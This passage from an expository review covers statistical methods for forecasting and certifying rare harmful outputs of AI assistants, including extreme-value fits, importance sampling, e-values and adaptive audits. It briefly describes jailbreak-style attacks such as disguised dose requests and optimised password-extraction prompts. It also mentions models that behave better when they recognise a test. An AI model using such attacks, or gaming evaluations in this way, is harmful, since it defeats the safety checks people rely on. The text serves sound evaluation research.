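which rises with $p$ but spreads out the very small values. Next they rank the scores. If there are $m$ prompts, about $i/(m+1)$ of all prompts should score above the $i$-th highest. Writing $S(\psi)$ for the share that score above $\psi$, they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

To forecast the score that one prompt in $n$ will exceed, they set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score, which gives $-(\log n+b)/a$. They then convert this score back into a probability.

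The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to plan for floods higher than any on record. For many distributions, the largest of many draws follows one of three standard forms. In one of these, the Gumbel, the logarithm of $S$ falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores are of the Gumbel type. They motivate this assumption by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and then check whether it works.

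Suppose the company tests 1,000 logged requests and the fitted line passes through the first two rows of this table. The remaining rows follow from the line.

| One request in | Has a failure probability of at least | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | forecast |

Written as powers of ten, the probabilities are $10^{-4}$, $10^{-3}$, $10^{-2.25}$ and so on, and each exponent is three quarters of the one before. If the system answered each of the 1,000 requests once, it would probably not fail on any of them, yet the line implies that a month of a million requests will include one on which the system fails about one time in twenty.

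The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of prompts whose failure probability $p_i$ exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one response, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. That chance can be high even if every $p_i$ is tiny.

### How far the line held

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological tasks. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each task. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these requests and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

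Across all sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed must have been off by more than three on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

In most of these tests, $p$ was the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which a developer can compute without generating any responses. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues generated 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 requests and counted how many contained the key information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the forecasts covered at most 10,000 requests. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown under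 different system prompts. None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, and every forecast was about prompts from the same source as the test prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real users' messages. They used WildChat prompts marked as toxic and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest failure probability was too low for all eleven open-weight models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though they had split the prompts between the two sets at random.

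The paper attributes the forecast errors to three sources. The first is noise from having only ten points, which on average makes the usual version of the forecast slightly too high. The second is curvature: if the true tail bends away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The third is a rare kind of prompt that is much riskier than the rest. If the test set contains none of these prompts, the line describes only the ordinary ones and the forecast is too low.

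To study that last case, Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts contains none of them 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts contains at least one 94% of the time. A better curve wouldn't have helped, because the scores of ordinary prompts may contain no information about the attacks.

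They address this by fine-tuning the model so that the straight line forecasts its worst failures accurately. In the password game, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the fine-tuning, which barely altered the model, reduced the error about threefold. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have. They acknowledge that training against a risk score can also make it a worse measure of risk, for instance if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply.

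### Making rare failures common

Estimating a small $f(x)$ by counting takes many responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely response. When it gave 10,000 responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

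Researchers can get the same information from fewer responses through importance sampling, the method Owen used for late software projects. They add a fixed direction to the model's internal activations to make an unsafe copy that complies far more often. They then weight each response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy, just as testers can weight inputs by $P(x)/Q(x)$. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they can use the unsafe copy to generate only the opening and the original model to generate the rest. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to measure a probability of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which a developer has but most auditors don't.

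Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the worst rewording. The first figure is too small to check by sampling responses, but the gap is so large that we can learn little about other wordings of a request by testing one.

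With these better estimates of $f(x)$, they repeated Jones and colleagues' exercise and accurately forecast the worst case among unseen requests. The test was easy because almost every "unseen" request was a rewording of one used for fitting. They had split the 7,725 rewordings at random, with 30% for fitting and 70% for checking.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate how often a small model, given random text, would choose a particular word or word fragment next. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton found the true values by running each model about 4.3 billion times, then gave each method only 65,536 runs. The best methods searched for inputs that produce the output, then reweighted them to correct for the search. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations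 and extending it into the tail did worse, but still beat random sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that search often finds no example of the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero, which is easy to mistake for evidence of safety. The paper also objects that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate did better, so a developer worried about catastrophes might reasonably choose the older method.

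Parulekar and Liu's method belongs to a family called splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A tester draws some prompts, keeps the 10% with the worst responses, creates variations of them whose responses are at least as bad, and repeats. Suppose three rounds each keep 10% of the prompts, and 20% of the prompts in the final set produce failures. The estimated failure rate is then $0.1^3\times0.2$, or one in 5,000.

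In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to estimate how often a prompt sets off an extremely long response from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They needed as few as 200 responses and no access to the models' internals. But splitting and reweighting both need an exact rule for how often each prompt occurs, and no such rule exists for what people type. Wu and Hilton drew each piece of text independently from a fixed list. Eshra and colleagues turned random numbers into prompts with a second language model, and the probabilities depend on which second model they use. They describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often a failure will happen in deployment.

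### When users change

All of these forecasts depend on future inputs resembling the ones sampled. For the average rate of a fairly common failure, that assumption has held up reasonably well. Changes in traffic alone made OpenAI's forecasts wrong by a factor of at most 2.5, and forecasts based on conversations from a different product era still had the right order of magnitude for most behaviours.

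A small change in how people use the assistant can affect the highest-risk inputs much more than the overall failure rate. Suppose a trick for getting doses spreads online, one request in 100,000 uses it, and it works half the time. The overall failure rate rises by only 0.0005 percentage points. But the company forecast that one request in a million would have a failure probability of at least 5.4%, and now about ten in every million have a failure probability of 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two distributions of risk scores can be as close as you like on standard measures and still differ by any amount in their highest scores, if the deployment is large enough. When they fitted the line to only the mildest attacks in their password game and forecast the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

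Jones and colleagues did not test changes of this kind, and they expect attackers to adapt to the model. They suggest that developers keep tracking the highest failure probability among incoming requests after release and update the line. That would let a developer notice a new attack while it still rarely works, unless it works well from the start.

New features are harder to plan for. Williams and colleagues studied successive models used in much the same way, and they caution that their results are not evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. If the company next lets its assistant read users' prescription records, last month's logs will contain no conversations of that kind to replay.

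## When do hand-picked hard cases show more than random ones?

The company's staff devoted 80% of their tests to medical requests because they expected problems there. This made the tests a poor estimate of the overall failure rate, but it should have helped the staff find failures. Software engineers argued for much of the 1980s and 1990s about whether testers who target likely failures do better than random testing.

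### Dividing inputs into classes

In partition testing, a tester divides the possible inputs into non-overlapping classes, like the strata of the assistant's use, and runs at least one test from each. Ideally, the inputs in a class all pass or all fail, so one can represent the rest. *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) compared partition testing with drawing tests at random from all inputs, and its simulations suggested that random testing may often be more cost effective.

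Hamlet and Taylor (1990) describe one of those simulations in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. The program had 25 classes of input. Each class had a 2% chance of failing almost always, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. Running one test from each class was only slightly more likely to find a failure than running 25 random tests, and 32 random tests were as likely to find one as the 25 tests chosen by class. Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they varied the number of classes, the failure rates and the number of tests per class. Random testing was still at least 80% as effective in every case.

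They also noticed that the simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than released software should. In further simulations with rarer failures, partition testing sometimes clearly outperformed random testing, but only when it put extra tests where the failures were. The uniformity of the classes mattered much less.

Both outcomes are possible for the assistant. Suppose the company runs 300 tests, 100 in each stratum. The table shows how this plan compares with testing 300 random requests, depending on where the failures lie.

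| Where the assistant fails | Overall failure rate | Chance that 100 tests per stratum find a failure | Chance that 300 random tests find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of disguised medical requests | 0.005% | 99.4% | 1.5% |
| 1% of ordinary requests | 0.9% | 63% | 93% |

The equal split does much better in the first row because it gives a third of the tests to a stratum that makes up 0.1% of use. It does worse in the second row because the stratum that makes up 90% of use also gets only a third of the tests.

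Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, looked for conditions under which partition testing cannot lose. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, restate the most practical one: if all classes are the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure. They extend this to classes of any size, provided each gets tests in proportion to its size. With $w_h$ as a stratum's share of use and $r_h$ as its failure rate, the chance that all $n$ tests pass is then

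$$\prod_h(1-r_h)^{w_h n}\;\le\;\Big(\sum_h w_h(1-r_h)\Big)^{n}=(1-R_P)^n,$$

because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights. The right-hand side is the chance that $n$ random tests all pass. (Chen and colleagues measure size by counting inputs, but the algebra is the same for shares of use.) No other way of dividing the tests is safe for every program.

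Dividing tests among types of request in proportion to how common each type is protects a tester who knows nothing about where the failures are. A tester who does know something would waste that knowledge by dividing them this way. For example, disguised medical requests would get only 0.3 of a test out of 300.

Proportional division isn't always the best choice when the failure rates are unknown, though. If the failure rates of the classes are independent and have the same expected value, then one test from each class is, on average, at least as likely to find a failure as the same number of random tests. A tester who expected the same failure rate in all three strata was unlucky that the rate among ordinary requests was 1%.

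### What a clean run bounds

Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, defended partition testing against the earlier negative results. Chen and colleagues use a measure of theirs, the failure rate at which random testing would be exactly as likely to find a failure as the chosen plan:

$$r^*=1-\prod_h(1-r_h)^{n_h/n}.$$

For the equal split, $r^*$ is 1.7% when the failures are in disguised requests, compared with a true overall rate of 0.005%. When the failures are in ordinary requests, $r^*$ is 0.33%, compared with a true overall rate of 0.9%.

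If all 300 tests pass, the standard upper confidence bound of 1% applies to $r^*$, but the company wants a bound on $R_P$. Dividing the tests proportionally among the strata guarantees that $r^*$ is at least as high as $R_P$, so the 1% bound also holds for $R_P$. If each stratum instead gets 100 tests, ordinary requests alone bring the overall bound to about 2.7%, even if staff drew the tests at random within each stratum.

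Hamlet and Taylor argue that testers place too much confidence in small sets of chosen inputs. A careful tester might divide the inputs into 100 classes, try one from each and see no failures. Even if this is as good as 100 random tests, it shows with high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes millions of random tests, and choosing the classes well can't make up for running far fewer.

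### Finding failures to fix them

Developers look for failures mainly so that they can fix them. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini, 1998) therefore compares testing methods by the failure rate that remains after repairs. It compares debug testing, in which the tester looks for failures, with operational testing, in which the tester draws inputs as often as users would send them and waits for failures to appear.

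Take a group of failing inputs that one repair would fix. Let $q$ be the chance that a request in real use belongs to it, and $d$ the chance that a debug test does. After $T$ tests, the expected failure rate that remains is

$$q(1-d)^T\ \text{for debug testing,}\qquad q(1-q)^T\ \text{for operational testing.}$$

Debug testing is better whenever $d$ is greater than $q$. If the two kinds of test differ in cost and both probabilities are small, debug testing is better when $d$ times the number of debug tests the developer can afford is greater than $q$ times the number of operational tests the developer can afford.

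With several such groups, the expected rates add up, and the method that finds more failures can leave the worse system. In one example, a program has a large group of failing inputs that accounts for 1% of use and five small groups that account for 0.1% each. The developer wants a failure rate of 1% or less and can run six tests. A debug tester with good instincts runs one test in each of six areas, with a 50% chance of hitting each small group and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. This tester finds at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for six operational tests. But the debug tester reaches the target only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8%, because reaching it requires fixing either the large group or all five small ones. (The average remaining failure rate is still slightly lower with debug testing, at 1.24% against 1.44%.)

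The company's tests have a similar imbalance. Disguised requests produced five of the 12 failures, at a much higher rate than open medical requests. Fixing all five would reduce the weighted estimate from 0.104% to 0.099%, while fixing the failures on open medical requests would reduce it to 0.005%.

This measure counts only how often failures happen. A failure that could kill someone may deserve attention no matter how rare it is. Hamlet and Taylor think partition testing is the only way to look for catastrophic failures, since random testing would almost never produce one.

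Frankl and colleagues also assume that repairs are perfect and never cause new failures. This assumption fits language models poorly, because developers usually repair them with more training or new instructions, either of which can change behaviour elsewhere. A test set also loses much of its value as evidence once the developer has used it to guide repairs. If the company retrains its assistant until it passes all 100 disguised prompts, it can no longer infer much from those passes about how the assistant handles other disguised prompts. Debug testing may have made the system very reliable, but the developer needs operational testing to show that it is.

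### How much a pass is worth

One confirmed dose recommendation refutes the claim that the assistant never makes one, however staff found the prompt. A pass supports compliance only to the extent that a non-compliant system would probably have failed the same test. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, define testability as the probability that a test leads to a rejection if the program is faulty. This probability depends on the judge as well as the input.

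Kaur writes the same idea as a ratio. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a testing procedure elicits a failure from an unacceptable system, and $q_0$ the chance that it elicits one from an acceptable system. The developer has to say what these words mean, for example a failure rate on disguised requests of 5% for an unacceptable assistant and 0.1% for an acceptable one. The results then multiply the odds that the system is unacceptable by

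$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}\ \text{after } n \text{ independent passes,}\qquad \frac{q_1}{q_0}\ \text{after one failure.}$$

If "acceptable" means that the system never fails, $q_0$ is the false-alarm rate, which is close to zero for a failure that people have checked and reproduced.

Suppose an expert spends a day trying to get a dose out of the assistant, and $q_1$ is 0.9. If $q_0$ is 0.1, a pass multiplies the odds that the system is unacceptable by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If $q_0$ is 0.85, a pass multiplies them by 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. The table shows the probability that the system is unacceptable after each result, starting from even odds.

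| $q_1$ | $q_0$ | After one pass | After five passes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.002% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 40% | 12% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Five passes with the second procedure are slightly weaker evidence than one pass with the first. Both procedures break an unacceptable system 90% of the time, so they would look equally good if a developer reported only that attack success rate. An attack that works on nearly every system, safe or not, has a high success rate, but its results don't distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.

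A procedure with a low success rate can give strong evidence that a system violates its specification but little evidence that it complies. If $q_1$ is 0.2 and $q_0$ is 0.001, a failure multiplies the odds of a violation by 200, while a pass reduces them by only a fifth. A procedure meant to show a violation needs a low $q_0$, and one meant to show compliance needs a high $q_1$.

Suppose the staff draw 100 prompts that fairly represent disguised requests, and the assistant passes them all. If an unacceptable system fails 5% of such prompts and an acceptable one fails 0.1%, then by these formulas the odds that the assistant is unacceptable fall by a factor of about 150. If the two kinds of system behave identically on all other requests, passing 100 random requests would lower those odds by only half a percent. The hard prompts therefore give much stronger evidence than random ones, but only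 about disguised requests.

### Reference systems

The developer can't learn $q_1$ from the system it is testing, because it doesn't know whether that system is acceptable. If the attacker finds no failures, the assistant may be safe, or the attacker may not be skilled enough to make it fail. To tell which, the developer needs the same attacker to try the procedure on a reference system that is known to fail. Kaur calls this a positive control. The company could use an early version of the assistant that had not yet learned the dose rule. Kaur reports that AI laboratories routinely build such reference systems but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed against them.

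A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of $q_1$. If nine campaigns out of ten succeed against the reference, the 95% interval for $q_1$ runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. With $q_0$ at 0.1, a pass on the real assistant would cut the odds ninefold if $q_1$ were 90%, but would only about halve them if $q_1$ were 56%.

The reference also has to fail in the way that a bad version of the real system would. Bertolino and Strigini discuss this problem for conventional software, where engineers deliberately insert faults and count how many their tests catch. Simple artificial faults may be realistic in small procedures, but many failures in large, mature systems come from subtle mismatches between parts. These are hard to imitate, so the count can be misleading. Similarly, if the reference assistant gave a dose to anyone who asked, almost any attacker would look skilled, and $q_1$ would be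 too high for an assistant that fails only when a story is convincing enough. It would also be too high if the real system behaved better whenever it recognised a test.

Estimating $q_0$ is harder still, since it requires systems that the developer already knows to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit when there is no good estimate, which is cautious because a higher $q_0$ makes a pass count for less.

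### Why a hundred linked probes are one trial

The exponent $n$ counts independent runs of the whole procedure. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has completed one run. For a second run, someone has to start again with a different attacker or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour is to count each message as a separate run.

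The error can be large. A hundred independent disguised prompts without a failure cut the odds 150-fold in the example above. Suppose instead that all hundred messages develop one story about a sick character, and that an unacceptable assistant falls for this story half the time while an acceptable one almost never does. If the assistant doesn't fall for it, the odds drop by about half. (There are valid ways to analyse a sequence in which each probe depends on the last, but they don't treat the probes as separate draws.)

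### Does passing the hardest cases cover the easier ones?

A developer might argue that hand-picking test inputs doesn't matter if they are hard enough, because an assistant that withstands the most devious requests will also handle the simple ones.

This argument needs an ordering of difficulty. Write $f(x)$, as before, for the probability that the system fails on input $x$. The strong version of the assumption is that for every request $x$ in real use there is a tested prompt $h$ with $f(x)\le f(h)$. A weaker version is enough to carry over a bound on the average:

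$$R_P\le R_Q.$$

If a system were at least as likely to fail on the hard prompts as on prompts in real use, passing 299 tests on hard prompts would exclude a 1% failure rate in real use with 95% confidence, without a random sample. But the prompts have to be hard for the system being tested, and testers usually rank prompts by how hard they look to people or how often earlier models failed on them.

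On tests of ability, average scores are mostly lower on harder problems. In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a benchmark of planning problems in Bangla, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy falls from 96.0% on easy problems to 69.0% on hard ones. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, every model scores lower on advanced problems than on easy ones. The gaps range from 0.6 to 18.1 percentage points, but only one is clearly more than noise in the main statistical comparison.

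Sometimes the pattern reverses, and a model does better on harder problems. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a small DeepSeek model got 4.5% of low-difficulty problems right in Swahili and 35.7% of medium-difficulty ones. The model had almost entirely stopped using Swahili on the harder problems, and the paper suggests that switching to a stronger language helped. On *BANGLAPLAN*, Qwen3.5-27B, run without extended reasoning, produced valid plans for 37.2% of easy problems and only 7.4% of hard ones, but its success at recognising requests that no plan could satisfy rose from 54.0% on easy problems to 67.0% on hard ones. Turning down a request is closer to what the dose rule requires of the assistant than producing a plan is.

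Averages don't test the strong version of the assumption, which is about individual inputs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, did test it, using pairs of questions in which the steps or knowledge needed for the easy one are a proper subset of those needed for the hard one. An easy question might ask how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard one how many windows if each bedroom has two. With $P(a_i)$ and $P(b_i)$ as the chances of answering the easy and hard questions of pair $i$ correctly, they calculate the chance of getting the easy question right given a correct answer to the hard one:

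$$\frac{\sum_i P(a_i)P(b_i)}{\sum_i P(b_i)}.$$

When the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, solved a hard question, it also solved the easier version 92.2% of the time, averaged across mathematics, coding and following instructions. This would be 100% if success on the hard question guaranteed success on the easier one. In coding the figure was 88.1%, hardly better than the model's 85.5% on all the easy coding questions, so knowing that it had solved the hard version did little to predict whether it would solve the easy one. Some of the errors came from misreading the question or being distracted by irrelevant details. Yang and colleagues found that stronger models were usually more consistent, so current models probably do better than the ones they tested.

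All of these experiments measure whether a model can do something, but the company wants to know whether its assistant will refrain from doing something. The cases that staff consider harder could easily be easier for the assistant to refuse. Staff would call a long story about a dying character with the user's exact weight harder than a tired parent's question about whether 5 ml is all right for a 14-kilo child. But the assistant might refuse the story and answer the parent, because the story looks like an attack, possibly one it has seen thousands of times in training, and the parent's question doesn't.

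The non-violent wrongdoing category in OpenAI's replay study provides some evidence on actual misbehaviour. In that category, GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt but still misbehaved in use. This doesn't refute the weaker ordering, because the model could have had a true failure rate of 0.1% on hard prompts, well above its rate in use, and still passed every prompt in a set of ordinary size.

The company could test the ordering directly by adapting Yang and colleagues' design. For each disguised prompt that the assistant passes, staff would write a plain version that asks for the same dose without the story. Each plain version that the assistant fails is a counterexample to the ordering. If 100 independent pairs produce no counterexamples, the upper confidence bound on the share of counterexamples among pairs built this way is about 3%.

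## Can testers choose the next input after seeing results?

A person looking for faults usually chooses each input in light of earlier results and stops after seeing enough. If the assistant gives an uncertain answer to a question about children's medicine, for example, the tester will ask another on the same topic. Ordinary confidence bounds and p-values assume that earlier results affect neither the number of tests nor the choice of inputs. (A p-value is the probability of results at least as extreme as the observed ones if some hypothesis is true.) Newer methods drop the assumption about the number of tests entirely, and much of the assumption about the choice of inputs.

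### Stopping at a convenient moment

Suppose the company wants to exclude a failure rate of 1% and plans 299 random tests, all of which must pass. One fails, so the staff extend the run to 473 tests, where one failure is allowed. If a second test fails, they continue to 628, where two are allowed. Each plan is valid if the company commits to it at the start, but using them one after another gives a bad assistant several chances to pass. An assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5.0% chance of passing at 299 tests, 7.6% by 473 and 9.3% by 628. It would be certain to pass eventually if the staff were willing to extend the run forever.

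Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, describe the same problem in psychology, where a researcher checks the p-value after every few subjects and stops once it drops below 0.05. In most common situations this will eventually happen even if there is no effect to find, and it can happen fairly quickly. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates a survey in which nothing affects the answers and computes a p-value every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. In about 35% of the simulations, the p-value fell to 0.05 or below at some point. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that people who test AI products often use only 10 to 50 cases and decide along the way which to add and when to stop.

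Leaderboards that rank AI models have this problem too. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the standings 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs.

Stopping early can also hide rare events. An assistant that fails once in a hundred requests has a 61% chance of passing the first 50, so testers may stop there believing its failure rate is zero. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents software for ending evaluations early that tries to avoid missing rare successes, as when a model succeeds on only 1% of attempts. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software treats the uncertainty as five times wider than calculated, so testing continues for longer.

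### A bet that should not make money

One way to allow for repeated looks is to treat testing as betting. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis, for example that the assistant passes at least 90% of some kind of request. The bettor suspects that the true figure is 70%. Each result multiplies the bettor's wealth by its probability at a 70% pass rate divided by its probability at 90%:

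$$\text{pass: } \frac{0.7}{0.9}\approx 0.78, \qquad \text{failure: } \frac{0.3}{0.1}=3.$$

If the assistant passes 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3, which is 1 after rounding. If it passes more often, the average is below 1. So if the hypothesis is true, the bettor's wealth can't grow on average, no matter how the bettor decides when to stop. Statisticians call a record of wealth with this property an *e-process*.

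This property limits false alarms. Let $p$ be the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 when the hypothesis is true. A bettor who plans to stop if that happens will finish with at least $20p$ on average. But the average can't exceed the one unit the bettor started with, so $p$ is at most 1/20. More generally, the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, a result known as Ville's inequality. So a tester who rejects the hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20 will reject a true one at most 5% of the time, even if they check the wealth after every result.

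Three failures in a row bring the wealth to 27, which is enough. If the tester had planned exactly three tests, the same failures would be stronger evidence, with a p-value of 0.001. The e-process gives the equivalent of 1/27, or 0.037, because it lets the tester stop at any time. Stopping early can also reduce the number of tests needed. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with error rates of 5% in both directions. The best fixed-length test takes 280 flips. A betting test that also stops when the wealth falls to 0.05 takes about 140 on average.

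The bettor has to place each bet before seeing its result. In a simulation in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), a test that stopped when the wealth reached 20 rejected a true hypothesis 4.2% of the time, but 22.5% of the time when the alternative was a best fit to the data.

A poorly chosen alternative can make the test miss real failures, though it doesn't cause false alarms. With the multipliers above, the wealth tends to grow only if the pass rate is below about 81%. An assistant that passes 85% of the time breaks the 90% requirement, but the bettor would usually lose money against it.

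### Betting against every group

Betting lets testers decide when to stop as results come in, but it doesn't settle which inputs they should test. Khosravi and Huo's method, for example, requires the test items to come in random order and doesn't allow testers to choose them based on earlier results. If a tester looks for hard inputs, the average result on those inputs is a poor guide to the average over all inputs.

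Zhou and colleagues get round this by testing a different hypothesis. What they call the model's hypothesis is that every group of inputs above a minimum size meets the required pass rate. If $\mu(S)$ is group $S$'s share of real use and $V(S)$ is the system's pass rate on it, the hypothesis is

$$V(S)\ge c\quad\text{for every group } S \text{ with } \mu(S)\ge\varepsilon.$$

This hypothesis puts numbers on the stratum claim, where ε is the smallest share that counts as sizeable and $c$ is the required pass rate. In each round, the tester picks any group of at least that size, draws one input from it at random and bets that the system will fail. If the hypothesis is true, every group the tester could pick has a pass rate of at least $c$, so no bet is favourable. The tester can base the choice of group on all the earlier results and doesn't need to plan or explain it. If the tester's wealth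 reaches 20, the tester rejects the hypothesis and concludes that some sizeable group fails too often.

The hypothesis is more demanding than it looks, because any set of inputs counts as a group. With ε at 5% and $c$ at 90%, an assistant that fails on 1% of use violates the hypothesis, because those inputs and another 4% that pass form a group with a 5% share and a pass rate of only 80%. But the hypothesis allows failures confined to a small enough share of use. If the assistant failed every disguised medical request (0.1% of use) and nothing else, every group with a 5% share would have a pass rate of at least 98%. A company that cares about disguised requests has to set ε at 0.1% or lower.

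A tester may also need a long time to find a weak group, and the bettor loses money in the meantime. After 40 passes, the bettor in the example would need 12 failures in a row to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by dividing the initial stake among bets that start at different times. If the bettor had set aside 1% of the stake for a bet starting at test 41, seven failures in a row would be enough. They also let the bettor estimate the failure rate from earlier results instead of fixing it at the start, which helps when the first guess is poor.

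### What it means to pass

Failing to find a failing group does not show that none exists. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second hypothesis, the auditor's, that from some point within the first $m$ tests onward, every group the auditor chooses will have a pass rate below $c$. The system passes the audit if the results contradict this hypothesis.

The bettor now bets that the pass rate is above $c$. Suppose $c$ is 90% and the bettor thinks the chosen groups pass 97% of the time. A pass multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.08 and a failure multiplies it by 0.3. It takes 40 passes in a row for the wealth to reach 20, and each failure cancels about 16 passes.

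This bet can start only at test $m$. Two auditors could make identical choices up to that point, after which one finds a failing group and stays with it while the other never finds one. Their earlier results look the same, so a rule that passed the system early would do so equally often for both. If the rule wrongly passes the system at most 5% of the time for the first auditor, it can correctly pass it that early at most 5% of the time for the second. Zhou and colleagues prove that no method valid under repeated checking can do better. With $m$ at 40, the bettor in the example could declare a pass at test 79 at the earliest.

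Certifying a strict requirement still takes many tests when the search is adaptive. If the required pass rate is 99.9%, the boldest bet is that the chosen groups never fail, and each pass then multiplies the wealth by 1/0.999. The wealth reaches 20 after 2,995 passes in a row, the same number needed with a random sample.

Even then, the pass shows only that the auditor's search hadn't settled on failing groups by test $m$, which would also be true of an auditor who asked only about spreadsheets. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the system itself if, whenever a failing group exists, the search eventually leads to groups with pass rates below $c$ and stays there. The two hypotheses then become exact opposites as $m$ grows without limit.

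A search that samples inputs at random and trains a model to predict which will fail qualifies if the model's predictions become accurate with enough data, which is hard to verify for a chat assistant. The theorem also doesn't give a value of $m$ that is large enough, and Zhou and colleagues leave measuring an auditor's quality to future work.

### Two experiments

The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions written for graduate-level experts. Zhou and colleagues simulated an AI system by assigning it a probability of answering correctly for each combination of subject and education level. The required accuracy was 85%, and a group below that counted as failing only if it contained at least 5% of the inputs. Biology and physics met the accuracy requirement in every version of the system. Chemistry fell short in three flawed versions, with accuracy of 25–40%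 in the worst and 60–77% in the mildest. In a sound version, chemistry accuracy was 92–96%.

Several automated auditors examined each version, with 100 runs per setting, up to 250 questions per run and $m$ set to 40. The auditors differed in how they chose questions:

- One sampled evenly across known groups.
- Another used a prediction model trained beforehand on 30 extra questions.
- An adaptive auditor retrained its prediction model after every answer and went after questions that it expected the system to get wrong.
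- An "oracle" already knew where the flaw was.

The oracle could expose a flawed system in 15 to 25 questions. The adaptive auditor found flaws much more often than the two auditors with fixed plans, and did best when it both estimated the failure rate and divided its stake among starting times. The fixed-plan auditors frequently passed flawed systems. Those passes were statistically correct, since the searches had failed to settle on chemistry, but they would mislead a customer who heard only that the system had passed an audit. In the sound version, no method reported a failing group. The better searchers took longer to pass it because they kept finding the weaker questions.

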